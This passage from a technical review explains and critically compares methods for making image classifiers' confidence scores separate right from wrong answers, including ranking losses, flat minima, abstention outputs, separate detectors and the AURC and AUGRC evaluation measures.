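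Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest distillation when memory is limited. A single student network learns to reproduce the ensemble's averaged probabilities, so each new input takes only one pass. To keep the ensemble's ranking, the student has to learn from the input alone which inputs the members would disagree on. In the earlier example, it would have to give B a confidence of 0.70, even though two of the three original networks gave it 0.95.

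## Methods built to detect likely errors

Label smoothing, focal loss and deep ensembles change how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but they were developed for other goals, such as accuracy or calibration. Other methods aim at this separation directly, by shaping the ranking of confidences during training, letting the network abstain, or training a second model to detect the classifier's mistakes. Many of these methods learn from the classifier's mistakes on its training images, although a large network makes almost none.

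### Ranking images by their training history

The training run shows which images are hard, which the training set does not record. The network classifies easy images correctly from the first few epochs and gets hard ones wrong for most of the run. *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2020) turns this history into a training signal called correctness ranking loss.

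For each training image $i$, the method tracks $c_i$, the share of times so far that the network has classified it correctly. It then compares images in pairs and penalises the network if their confidences $\kappa_i$ and $\kappa_j$ do not reflect the difference in their histories:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; |c_i - c_j| - s_{ij}(\kappa_i - \kappa_j)\bigr)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if image $i$ has the better history, −1 if image $j$ does, and 0 if they are equal. The method adds this penalty, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to the ordinary loss. Comparing all pairs would be slow, so the method compares each image in a training batch only with the next one.

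Suppose that over 100 epochs the network has classified one image correctly 95 times and another 60 times, and that it now classifies both correctly with a confidence of 0.99. The ordinary loss is only 0.01 on each, so training on it alone would barely change either confidence. The ranking loss is 0.35, and it reaches zero only when the first confidence exceeds the second by at least 0.35. Since no confidence can exceed 1, the second must fall to 0.65 or lower.

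Whether it falls that far depends on $\lambda$. The ordinary loss pulls the second image's probability $p$ up with slope $1/p$, and each comparison with an easier image pushes it down with slope $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, one comparison cannot lower $p$, because $1/p$ is at least 1. But each image takes part in two comparisons, and if both are with easier images, they can push $p$ as low as 0.5.

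The main strength of this method is that the history remains informative after the network has learned every training image. Wang and colleagues found that, even with ordinary training, the logits reflect how early the network learned each image, and the ranking loss strengthens this relationship. The loss helps on new images only if whatever made training images slow to learn is also present in the new images that the network will misclassify. Mislabelled training images also have poor histories, even when the images themselves are not hard.

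Moon and colleagues reported that training with their ranking loss gave lower AURC than softmax confidence from ordinary training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with about the same or slightly higher accuracy. Zhu and colleagues later named this loss as one of only two methods they knew of that beat plain softmax confidence.

### Flat minima

Zhu and colleagues' method works on the network's weights instead of comparing images. A minimum of the training loss is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change a little. A small change in the weights can flip an answer if its top logit is only slightly larger than the next one, but not if it is much larger. Zhu and colleagues therefore expect a network at a flat minimum to have larger confidence gaps between right and wrong answers.

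Zhu and colleagues had a second reason to look for flat minima. The later edition of their study describes "reliable overfitting", in which a network's ability to detect its own errors easily overfits during training. Flat minima are known to reduce overfitting in general.

The method combines two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimisation first moves the weights $w$ a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

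$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert \nabla L(w) \rVert}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w + \epsilon)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every step takes two gradient computations instead of one, so training costs about twice as much. The other technique, stochastic weight averaging, keeps a running average of the weights from the later part of training and uses that average as the final network. New inputs still need only one pass.

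A simplified example shows how weight averaging can improve the ranking. Suppose we average the weights from three points in training. At these points, the logit gap between the network's answer and the alternative is 3, 3 and 3 on one input, and 3, −2 and 3 on another. The last network alone has a confidence of 0.953 on both. If the logits depended linearly on the weights, the averaged network would have gaps of 3 and 1.33, and so confidences of 0.953 and 0.791. Its confidence would be lower where the three networks disagree, as in a deep ensemble. Real networks are not linear in their weights, so this holds only approximately, and works best when the averaged weights are close together.

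Flatness itself cannot be what separates right from wrong answers, because it can change without affecting them. In a network with rectified linear units, the most common kind, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output and confidence the same. But the loss then rises more steeply in some directions and less steeply in others. The evidence is therefore stronger for two training techniques that tend to find flat minima than for flatness as a cause.

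According to Zhu and colleagues, the method greatly lowers confidence on wrong answers while keeping it high on right ones. It outperformed correctness ranking loss for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and it also improved calibration. The later edition adds an analysis based on a theoretical bound on generalisation error and reports the best results yet on training sets in which some classes are rare and on test images from changed conditions.

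Researchers invented both techniques to raise accuracy, so part of any improvement in AURC comes from fewer errors.

### RefCal

A newer method, RefCal, tries to improve separation through the network's internal features. It comes from Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, who use "refinement" for what is here called separation. They scale the feature vector $z_i$ of each training image to length 1 and define a loss from its nearest neighbours:

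$$\sum_i \Bigl( \min_{p} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z_i - z_p \rVert^2 \;-\; \min_{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z_i - z_n \rVert^2 \Bigr)$$

where $p$ runs over the other images of the same class and $n$ over images of other classes. An image with a squared distance of 0.2 to its nearest classmate and 1.0 to the nearest image of another class contributes −0.4. An image stuck in the wrong cluster, with distances of 0.9 and 0.3, contributes 0.3.

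RefCal minimises this loss indirectly, using supervised contrastive loss, an existing method that makes each image's features more similar to those of its own class than to those of other images in the batch. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues prove that the contrastive loss is always larger than theirs, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on their loss, though their loss may not fall at every step. The network first learns features with the contrastive loss for 1,000 epochs. Its weights then stay fixed while a linear classifier trains on the features for another 100 epochs, with an ordinary loss and any calibration loss the user chooses.

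Both losses use only the class labels, not whether an answer is right, on the assumption that tight, well-spaced clusters will leave the doubtful images between them. This assumption is questionable because label smoothing also produces tight clusters, yet it makes separating easy from hard inputs more difficult.

The table compares ordinary training with RefCal when neither uses a calibration loss. All figures are percentages, and "imbalanced" means some classes have far fewer training images than others.

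| Data and network | Accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 73.89 → 76.11 | 98.34 → 98.36 | 5.95 → 5.20 |
| CIFAR-100, EfficientViT | 47.77 → 56.78 | 95.07 → 96.00 | 29.53 → 9.67 |
| CIFAR-100, imbalanced, ResNet-50 | 47.57 → 58.46 | 94.00 → 96.22 | 21.70 → 13.79 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.64 → 64.74 | 98.30 → 98.64 | 7.34 → 6.21 |
| ImageNet, imbalanced, ResNet-18 | 41.76 → 42.18 | 98.30 → 98.10 | 16.11 → 10.82 |

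RefCal's accuracy gains are large on CIFAR-100, especially with imbalanced classes, and calibration improves in every row of the table. The AUC column is harder to interpret because the theory section uses AUC to compare right answers with wrong ones, while the experimental section describes it as a measure of how separable the classes are. The column seems to use the second meaning, since RefCal's baseline reaches 98%, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured AUROCs of 85% to 88% for right against wrong answers on CIFAR-100.

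The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a network with 100 classes always ranks the correct class second. All its answers are wrong, so there are no right ones to separate from them. Sorting pictures by their predicted probability of "cat" can still place cats above nearly all other pictures, which gives a high AUC between classes.

If AUC does measure class separation, the table contains no direct evidence that RefCal helps find errors. The best evidence in the paper is a pair of confidence histograms for imbalanced CIFAR-100, where the distributions for right and wrong answers overlap less after RefCal. But accuracy also rose by several points there, so the two histograms come from networks that make different mistakes.

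Other results call for caution. On imbalanced CIFAR-100, the network's accuracy is 45.35% with temperature scaling and 47.57% without it. Temperature scaling cannot change which class a network predicts, so the two figures must come from different networks. RefCal combines badly with some methods. Adding it to mixup on CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy from 78.30% to 74.81% and raised ECE from 5.49% to 27.02%. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues acknowledge such conflicts and suspect that some calibration methods suit their features better than others.

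### Training a network to abstain

Selective classification usually applies a threshold to the confidence of a finished network. *SelectiveNet*, by Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), makes abstaining part of the training instead. The network has a second output $g_i$ between 0 and 1, which states how fully it accepts input $i$. If $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss on that input, $\bar{g}$ the average acceptance and $c$ the coverage the user wants, the loss is

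$$\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i\,\ell_i}{\bar{g}} + \lambda \max(0,\, c - \bar{g})^2$$

The first term is the selective risk. The second stops the network from lowering its risk by rejecting almost everything.

For three examples with losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, a target coverage of 0.7 and $\lambda = 32$, accepting all three gives an objective value of 0.73. Rejecting the third reduces the risk to 0.1 and adds a penalty of 0.04, because coverage falls to 0.67, below the target. If the target were 0.9, the penalty would be 1.74, and accepting all three would give the lower objective value.

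A network trained this way could fail to learn from hard examples, since it can reject them. SelectiveNet therefore has a third output trained to classify every example, so that the shared features are learned from hard examples too. The acceptance score is tuned to one coverage, so a user who wants a different coverage has to train a new network.

*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) needs no target coverage. It treats classification as a horse race in which the network starts with a stake of 1. It can bet on any of the $K$ classes or hold some of the stake in reserve. A bet on the correct class pays $o$ times its size, a bet on any other class is lost, and the reserve keeps its value. In practice, the reserve is an extra class with its own logit. If $p_y$ is the bet on the correct class and $p_0$ the reserve, the loss is minus the logarithm of the money left after the race:

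$$-\log\bigl(o\,p_y + p_0\bigr)$$

The payoff $o$ is a number between 1 and $K$, chosen before training. A lower payoff makes betting less attractive and abstaining more common.

Suppose the payoff is 1.5 and the class the network ranks highest for an input has a true probability of 0.80. If the network bets 0.80 and reserves 0.20, it ends with 1.40 when right and 0.20 when wrong. The average logarithm of its money is then 0.8 × ln 1.40 + 0.2 × ln 0.20 = −0.053, below the zero it would get by not betting. The best choice is to bet 0.40 and reserve 0.60, which leaves it with 1.20 or 0.60 and raises the average to 0.044.

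In general, when the favourite has a true chance $q$ and the payoff is below 2, the best reserve is

$$p_0 = \frac{o}{o-1}\,(1-q)$$

until it reaches 1, which happens at $q = 1/o$. With a payoff of 1.5, the network should reserve 0.15 for an input with a chance of 0.95 and 0.60 for one with a chance of 0.80. For the sloppy digit that 60% of writers intend as a 4, it should reserve everything.

The formula also shows that a perfect gambler has no advantage over perfect softmax confidence. The gambler's reserve depends only on $q$, so it ranks inputs in the same order as softmax confidence does, except that it ties all inputs with $q$ below $1/o$. Any benefit in practice must therefore come from how imperfect networks learn.

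Training raises the reserve's logit on an example when $o\,p_y + p_0$ is below 1 and lowers it when the sum is above 1. At the start, the sum is below 1 for nearly every example, and a network with a low payoff may learn to put all its probability on the reserve. A few epochs of ordinary training can prevent this. Late in training, the sum is above 1 for almost every example, and the reserve shrinks.

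### Targets that follow the network's predictions

Self-adaptive training also adds an extra class, here called "unknown", but replaces the payoff with a moving target. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, use the loss

$$-\bigl[\,t \log p_y + (1-t)\log p_0\,\bigr], \qquad t \leftarrow \alpha\, t + (1-\alpha)\, p_y$$

where $p_0$ is now the probability of the unknown class. The target $t$ starts at 1 for each training image and moves towards the network's own probability for the correct class. If $\alpha = 0.9$ and the network keeps giving the correct class of some image only 0.20, the target falls to 0.48 after ten epochs, and the unknown class gets the other 0.52. The loss thus stops pressing the network to memorise images it cannot learn in any other way, and these images become training examples for the unknown class.

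In their own tests, Huang and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16. At 90% coverage, the error rate among accepted answers was about 2.9% with softmax confidence, 2.4% with SelectiveNet, 2.2% with Deep Gamblers and 1.9% with self-adaptive training. Some of the improvement came from higher overall accuracy. When the networks answered everything, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training had error rates of about 6.1%, compared with 6.8% for ordinary training. The ranking of inputs also seems to have improved. The 90% of answers accepted with softmax confidence contained nearly 40% of that network's errors, compared with just under 30% for self-adaptive training.

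A network trained with an unknown class can also learn to assign every input to it. *Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained with self-adaptive training on Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes, had an average accuracy of 13.54% with a standard deviation of 30.28 over five runs. The standard deviation is √5 times the mean, which is possible only if four runs scored essentially zero and the fifth about 68%. Random guessing would score 1%, so the four failed networks had probably learned to answer "unknown" every time.

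Their settings make this plausible. With 101 classes, an untrained network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.01. They used $\alpha = 0.9$ and let the targets move from the first epoch, so if the network learned slowly, the unknown class would have more than half of the target after seven epochs. Starting the moving targets later avoids this, but changing the loss during training also causes instability. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues saw spikes in the loss and calibration error at the switch.

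### Socrates loss

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues designed Socrates loss to keep the unknown class without switching losses. It adds two factors to self-adaptive training:

$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\bigl[\,t \log p_y + \beta\,(1-t)\log p_0\,\bigr], \qquad \beta = \max_{k \ne y} p_k - p_0$$

The factor in front comes from focal loss and gives less weight to easy examples. The maximum in $\beta$ runs over all classes, including "unknown", except the correct one. So $\beta$ is zero when "unknown" is the strongest alternative to the correct class, and positive when some wrong class is stronger.

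The paper gives an example with two classes, predator and non-predator, and $\gamma = 2$. A picture of a pink cat gets a probability of 0.5 for predator, which is correct, 0.3 for non-predator and 0.2 for unknown. The target $t$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, so the loss is 0.107. For a pink toy cat, the correct class still gets 0.5, but non-predator gets 0.2 and unknown gets 0.3. This makes $\beta$ zero and lowers the loss to 0.087. The loss therefore falls when the network shifts probability from a wrong class to the unknown class. An ordinary cat with 0.90 for predator and 0.08 for unknown has a loss of only 0.0009.

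This table shows test results for networks trained from scratch, in per cent. "Scaled" is the ordinary network after temperature scaling.

| Data and network | Accuracy: ordinary | Self-adaptive | Socrates | ECE: ordinary | Scaled | Self-adaptive | Socrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 97.19 | 97.21 | 97.25 | 1.58 | 1.57 | 0.60 | 2.49 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 88.46 | 88.29 | 88.42 | 9.09 | 4.67 | 9.00 | 4.39 |
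| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.06 | 66.14 | 71.26 | 13.17 | 3.03 | 12.23 | 3.45 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 77.79 | 75.41 | 77.39 | 10.17 | 2.90 | 8.60 | 2.86 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 49.00 | 42.82 | 49.07 | 16.42 | 1.83 | 21.91 | 4.10 |
| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 78.34 | 13.54 | 77.72 | 7.28 | 2.26 | 80.98 | 0.81 |

Socrates loss improved calibration in five of the six cases and changed accuracy by less than one point. Temperature scaling did about as well, with a lower ECE than Socrates loss in three cases and a higher one in the other three, though the two were almost equal for the ResNet-110. Self-adaptive training was designed for abstaining rather than calibration, and its ECE was fairly close to that of ordinary training in most cases.

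The unknown class may have contributed little to some of these results. For Food-101 and for two of the three CIFAR-100 networks in the table, the chosen $\alpha$ was 0.999. After 300 epochs, the original label still makes up 74% of such a target, so the unknown class gets at most 26%, and $\beta$ shrinks this further. For the ViT, the chosen $\alpha$ was 1, which removes the unknown term and leaves a focal loss with an unused class. The paper's proof that Socrates loss restrains overconfidence also leaves out this term, because it sets $t$ to 1. However, when Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues removed one component at a time for the VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, calibration got worse without the $\beta$ penalty.

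The largest model tested with Socrates loss was a ViT pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. It reached 91.83% accuracy, compared with 70.98% for ordinary training. However, accuracy with ordinary training had a standard deviation of 19 points over five runs, so some runs must have gone badly wrong, and the 21-point gap is not a fair measure of the method.

Socrates loss is included here for its design, which uses an unknown class. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues report that this class has a higher probability when the network fails, as a useful abstention score must. But they measured accuracy and calibration, not AUROC or selective risk, and left selective classification to future work.

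### Separate detectors

A separate detector is a second model trained to judge the classifier's answers without changing the classifier. This suits users who cannot retrain the classifier. Since the answers stay the same, any gain in AURC comes from ranking them better.

The best-known detector is ConfidNet, from *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019). It is trained to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. Suppose a classifier gives an image 0.60 for dog, 0.35 for cat and 0.05 for fox. The softmax confidence is 0.60 whatever the image shows, but the true-class probability is 0.60 if it shows a dog and 0.35 if it shows a cat.

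The probability that a classifier assigns to the true class would be an excellent error detector if the labels were known. With $K$ classes, the classifier's answer is always right if this probability is above $1/2$ and always wrong if it is below $1/K$, so right and wrong answers can overlap only between those values. The true class of a new input is unknown, so a small network learns to predict this probability from the activations in the classifier's penultimate layer. The network trains on the classifier's own training images by minimising the squared error.

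Corbière and colleagues tested ConfidNet on handwritten digits, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. ConfidNet detected errors better than softmax confidence did, but it raised AUROC by less than one percentage point on the two CIFAR sets.

Trust scores use distances instead of a learned prediction. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, first remove the training examples that lie in sparsely populated parts of their class. For a new input, they then compute

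$$\text{trust} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest example of any other class}}{\text{distance to the nearest example of the predicted class}}$$

Suppose a network classifies a barred 7 as a 2. If the nearest 2 in the training set is 6 away and the nearest 7 is 5 away, the trust score is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score below 1 means that the nearest training example belongs to a different class from the predicted one, so the score can flag this mistake even if softmax confidence is 0.99.

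Trust scores need only labelled training data, with no examples of mistakes, but they depend on a good measure of distance. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such as the pixels of a photograph, the nearest examples of different classes tend to be about equally far away, so the score stays close to 1. Zhu and colleagues consider trust scores impractical in such spaces. Measuring distance in the network's features reduces the number of dimensions, but if those features already place barred 7s among the 2s, a barred 7 misclassified as a 2 will still get a high score.

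The same limit applies to ConfidNet and any other detector that uses only the penultimate layer. An earlier layer may still respond to the bar, so some detectors use several hidden layers at once. This gives them more information but also more weights to fit. A linear detector has 512 weights for one layer with 512 activations and 2,048 for four such layers, while the number of mistakes available for training stays the same.

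### Too few mistakes to learn from

At the training accuracies that Singh and colleagues reported, a network misclassifies only 5 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and 300 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-100, but more than 280,000 of about 1.3 million in ImageNet. Detectors trained on the classifier's mistakes therefore have the fewest errors to learn from on the small datasets where researchers usually test them.

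ConfidNet is trained to predict the true-class probability, which equals the softmax confidence when the classifier is right. If the classifier is right on every training image, ConfidNet learns to reproduce the score it should improve on. Zhu and colleagues make the same objection to training detectors on misclassified images in general. SelectiveNet has little basis for accepting one image over another when every loss is close to zero, and the reserve in Deep Gamblers, its option to abstain, shrinks once the network predicts every training image correctly. Correctness ranking loss and self-adaptive training are less affected, because the first uses a record of earlier mistakes and the second stops the network from memorising its hardest images.

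The simplest remedy for the shortage of mistakes in the training set is to train the detector on held-out images, where the classifier makes mistakes at its normal rate. But the classifier can then no longer learn from those images, and if it is accurate and the held-out set is small, that set may contain no more mistakes than the much larger training set. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on held-out images, performance generally dropped.

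Cross-validation would provide more mistakes. The user splits the training set into five parts and trains five classifiers, each on four of the parts. Each image then has a prediction from the classifier that didn't train on it. At 95% accuracy, this gives 2,500 mistakes on 50,000 images. The method takes as many training runs as an ensemble of five, but only one classifier has to run on new inputs. The five classifiers each train on 20% less data than the final classifier, so their mistakes are not exactly the ones it will make.

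Another remedy is to add outliers, images that belong to none of the classes, to the training data. Zhu and colleagues found that the obvious approach, training the network to have low confidence on outliers, tends to make it underconfident on ordinary images that it classifies correctly, which makes errors harder to find. They found that other methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs tend to have the same effect.

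OpenMix, a 2023 method from several of the same researchers, blends outliers with ordinary training images instead. It works like mixup with an extra class for rejection, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% outlier has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for rejection. The network also trains on unblended images with hard labels, so its confidence can stay high on clear pictures of cats. From the blends, it learns to lower its confidence gradually as an image becomes less like any class.

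OpenMix trains a classifier on blends of training images and unrelated outlier images, which are easy to collect because they need no labels. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it detected errors better than softmax confidence from ordinary training and also improved accuracy. But a blend of a cat and an unrelated picture is an artificial doubtful case, not a mistake the classifier has made. Such blends can teach the network to be less confident about unclear images, but they don't indicate that it will misread a clear barred 7 as a 2.

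## How these methods compare with plain softmax confidence

Most of the results for methods built to detect likely errors come from their inventors. Independent comparisons, which test many methods under the same conditions, are less favourable. Plain softmax confidence usually does about as well as the scores designed to replace it, though it does clearly worse on some datasets. In several cases, which method does best depends on the measure used.

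### Many scores under one protocol

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared softmax confidence with ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers, test-time dropout and several outlier-detection scores. It also tested DeVries and Taylor's method, which trains a network to output its own confidence alongside its answer. The methods came from separate fields that used different measures, and nobody had compared ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and DeVries and Taylor's method with one another. Jaeger and colleagues used the same architecture and training procedure for every method wherever possible and averaged most results over five training runs.

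The comparison used six ordinary test sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, iWildCam (photographs from automatic wildlife cameras), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes) and CAMELYON (tissue scans). The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for convolutional networks; lower is better. "Dropout softmax" averages the softmax probabilities over 50 passes with dropout.

| Score | iWildCam | BREEDS | CAMELYON | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
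|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 62.3 | 8.19 | 10.1 | 70.2 | 5.62 | 4.85 |
| Dropout softmax | 52.6 | 7.79 | 6.93 | 67.0 | 5.23 | 4.75 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 8.30 | 5.04 | 72.7 | 5.32 | 4.81 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 95.8 | 9.71 | 33.8 | 91.3 | 5.22 | 7.27 |
| Deep Gamblers, reserve | 101 | 11.0 | 4.08 | 89.8 | 5.39 | 5.68 |
| Deep Gamblers, dropout softmax | 54.8 | 7.05 | 4.30 | 66.3 | 5.29 | 4.63 |

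None of the learned scores works well everywhere. ConfidNet's AURC is half that of softmax confidence on CAMELYON but more than double on iWildCam. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method consistently beats a softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures, including those on test images from changed conditions. They count dropout softmax as a softmax baseline. ConfidNet has a lower AURC than single-pass softmax confidence on three of the six datasets, although the difference on SVHN is under 1%. The gains on CAMELYON are large, but results there varied so much between runs that Jaeger and colleagues trained ten networks instead of five.

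The differences on the other datasets are often smaller than the effect of the training set-up. Jaeger and colleagues report an AURC of 70.2 for softmax confidence on CIFAR-100 in their main comparison but 77.4 in a separate test of numerical precision, presumably because the networks had different settings. The convolutional networks were also small by current standards, and the comparison left out correctness ranking loss and the flat-minima method of Zhu and colleagues, which have some of the better results against softmax confidence.

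Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make softmax confidence look worse than it is. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit is about 17 above its rivals. Two predictions with gaps of 18 and 25 therefore get the same confidence, even though their logits clearly rank one above the other. For a pretrained Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the outputs and lowered AUROC from 94.9% to 85.9%. A new score computed directly from the logits could therefore appear to beat softmax confidence by nine points just by avoiding the rounding. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic, or first dividing the logits by a large enough temperature, removes nearly all of the problem.

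### Better selection or a better classifier?

Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training both give the network an output for abstaining and also change how it learns to classify. A lower error rate among accepted answers could come from either change. On CIFAR-10, *Self-Adaptive Training* reports error rates of 3.37% at 95% coverage and 1.93% at 90%, compared with 4.55% and 2.89% for softmax confidence from ordinary training. But the method's error rate was also lower when it answered everything (6.05% against 6.79%). Huang and colleagues took the figures for ordinary training from earlier papers instead of retraining the networks.

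A rough calculation separates the effects of better classification and better ranking in self-adaptive training. If its ranking were as good as that of softmax confidence, so that the accepted answers contained the same share of all errors, its lower overall error rate would still reduce the error rate among accepted answers from 4.55% to 4.05% at 95% coverage and from 2.89% to 2.58% at 90%. Better classification thus accounts for about two fifths of the improvement at 95% coverage and a third at 90%.

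Training a network to abstain may also improve its softmax confidence, so the remaining improvement may not come from the abstention output. One can test this by ignoring the trained network's abstention output and ranking its answers by softmax probability instead. The last two rows of the earlier table show this comparison for Deep Gamblers. Dropout softmax had a lower AURC than the reserve on every dataset except CAMELYON, five of the six, and the difference was large on CIFAR-100 (66.3 against 89.8).

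Averaging over dropout passes accounts for part of that difference, so dropout softmax from an ordinary network is a fairer baseline for the training itself. Against this baseline, training with the Deep Gamblers loss lowered AURC on four of the six datasets, by 38% on CAMELYON and about 10% on BREEDS. So the loss often produces a better classifier, or better softmax confidence, and the user can usually discard the reserve. This fits the theory, in which a perfect gambler's reserve ranks inputs no better than perfect softmax confidence.

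### A survey of 523 classifiers

Softmax confidence varies widely in quality between networks. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, measured it for 523 trained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections. AUROC ranged from 77% to 88%, with a median of 85%, and was almost unrelated to accuracy (rank correlation 0.03). The network with the highest AUROC, a large Vision Transformer, was the fourth most accurate, but EfficientNet-V2-XL had the lowest AUROC despite being a strong classifier.

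For a user with a strict error limit, this spread matters more than most differences in the previous tables. One Vision Transformer could classify 47% of the images with 99% accuracy, or 80% with 95% accuracy. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach either accuracy at any coverage. Xia and colleagues later found label smoothing in the training code of several of the weaker model families.

Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in the training technique under study. Distillation, in which a network learns from the output probabilities of another network, improved AUROC and ECE the most. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet slightly lowered AUROC. It is unclear why distillation helps. The teacher's probabilities differ between a clear photograph and a doubtful one, so they could give the student information about which images are hard, but students improved even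 when their teachers had much worse AUROC and ECE than they did.

The success of the best Vision Transformers is just as hard to explain. Some were pretrained on 14 million images, while others used only the usual training set, and other Vision Transformers with similar architectures did much worse. Neither the amount of data nor strong augmentation separated the good ones from the rest. One of the successful training recipes used sharpness-aware minimisation, which is also one of the two components of Zhu and colleagues' flat-minima method, but others did not.

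The survey helps explain why studies disagree about temperature scaling. Scaling tended to raise AUROC for networks with a fitted temperature below 1 and lower it for those with a fitted temperature above 1. This fits the small drops that other researchers measured on overconfident CIFAR networks, which need a temperature above 1.

The evidence on test-time dropout conflicts. Galil and colleagues found that it consistently lowered AUROC on ImageNet, whereas in the table from Jaeger and colleagues, dropout softmax had a lower AURC than ordinary softmax confidence on all six datasets. Galil and colleagues ranked answers by the entropy of the averaged probabilities, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because dropout also improved results for entropy in the other study. Jaeger and colleagues observed that dropout improved accuracy, which is reflected in AURC but not in AUROC.

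Galil and colleagues also compared separation, measured by AUROC, with calibration, measured by ECE. Across all 523 networks, those with higher AUROC tended to have lower ECE, with a rank correlation of −0.44. The correlation was stronger among 33 ResNets, at −0.74. But among 28 XCiT networks it was 0.76, so the networks that were better at separating right from wrong answers tended to be worse calibrated. Someone who studied only one family could therefore have concluded either that the two properties support each other or that they conflict.

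### How the measure can decide the winner

ConfidNet has a higher AUROC than dropout softmax on both CIFAR datasets, as its inventors reported and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed. It also has a higher AURC, which is worse. ConfidNet is better at detecting its classifier's mistakes, but the network trained with dropout makes fewer mistakes.

Accuracy can affect AURC more than the quality of the confidence score does. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced the small convolutional network with a pretrained Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100, the AURC of softmax confidence fell from 0.077 to 0.014. Most of that drop came from accuracy, which rose from 73.3% to 91.6%, while AUROC rose only from 87.3% to 90.3%.

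Galil and colleagues give an extreme example of two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. One is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. The other is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.

| Measure | 95% model | 40% model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 50% | 100% | 40% model |
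| AURC | 0.05 | 0.23 | 95% model |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | 95% model |

(Galil and colleagues print 0.12 for the AURC of the 40% model, but the area under its curve is 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or 0.23. The order is the same.)

An investor who follows the 95% model on 100 shares makes 95 right calls and 5 wrong ones. With the 40% model, the investor acts only on answers with a confidence of 0.6 and makes 40 right calls and no wrong ones. The 95% model therefore gives 55 more right calls but also 5 more mistakes, so it is the better choice only if a mistake costs less than 11 right calls earn. No measure in the table includes the cost of a mistake, so none of them can identify the better model for every investor.

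#### AURC and its proposed replacement

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) accept that a measure should reward accuracy as well as ranking, but object that AURC gives far too much weight to a few very confident mistakes. Jaeger co-wrote the paper, although his 2022 paper had recommended AURC as the main measure.

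Let $e_k$ be the number of errors among the $k$ most confident of $n$ answers. AURC divides this by the number of accepted answers, while their replacement, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), divides it by the number of all answers:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{e_k}{k}, \qquad \text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{e_k}{n}$$

An error at position $r$ in the ranking counts towards every $e_k$ from $k = r$ onwards. It therefore adds roughly $\frac{1}{n}\ln(n/r)$ to AURC and about $\frac{1}{n}(1 - r/n)$ to AUGRC. In a test set of 10,000 images, an error in first place adds 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

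This difference can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose classifiers R and S each answer ten questions, and we order each one's answers from most to least confident. R's first and last answers are wrong, as are S's fourth, fifth and sixth.

| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 80% | 50% | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| S | 70% | 43% | 0.259 | 0.18 |

R is more accurate and ranks its answers better by AUROC, yet S has the better AURC. R's first mistake causes this, because it makes the selective risk 100% at the lowest coverage, 50% at the next and 33% at the one after. AUGRC puts R ahead. It always improves when accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays fixed, because in a large test set

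$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

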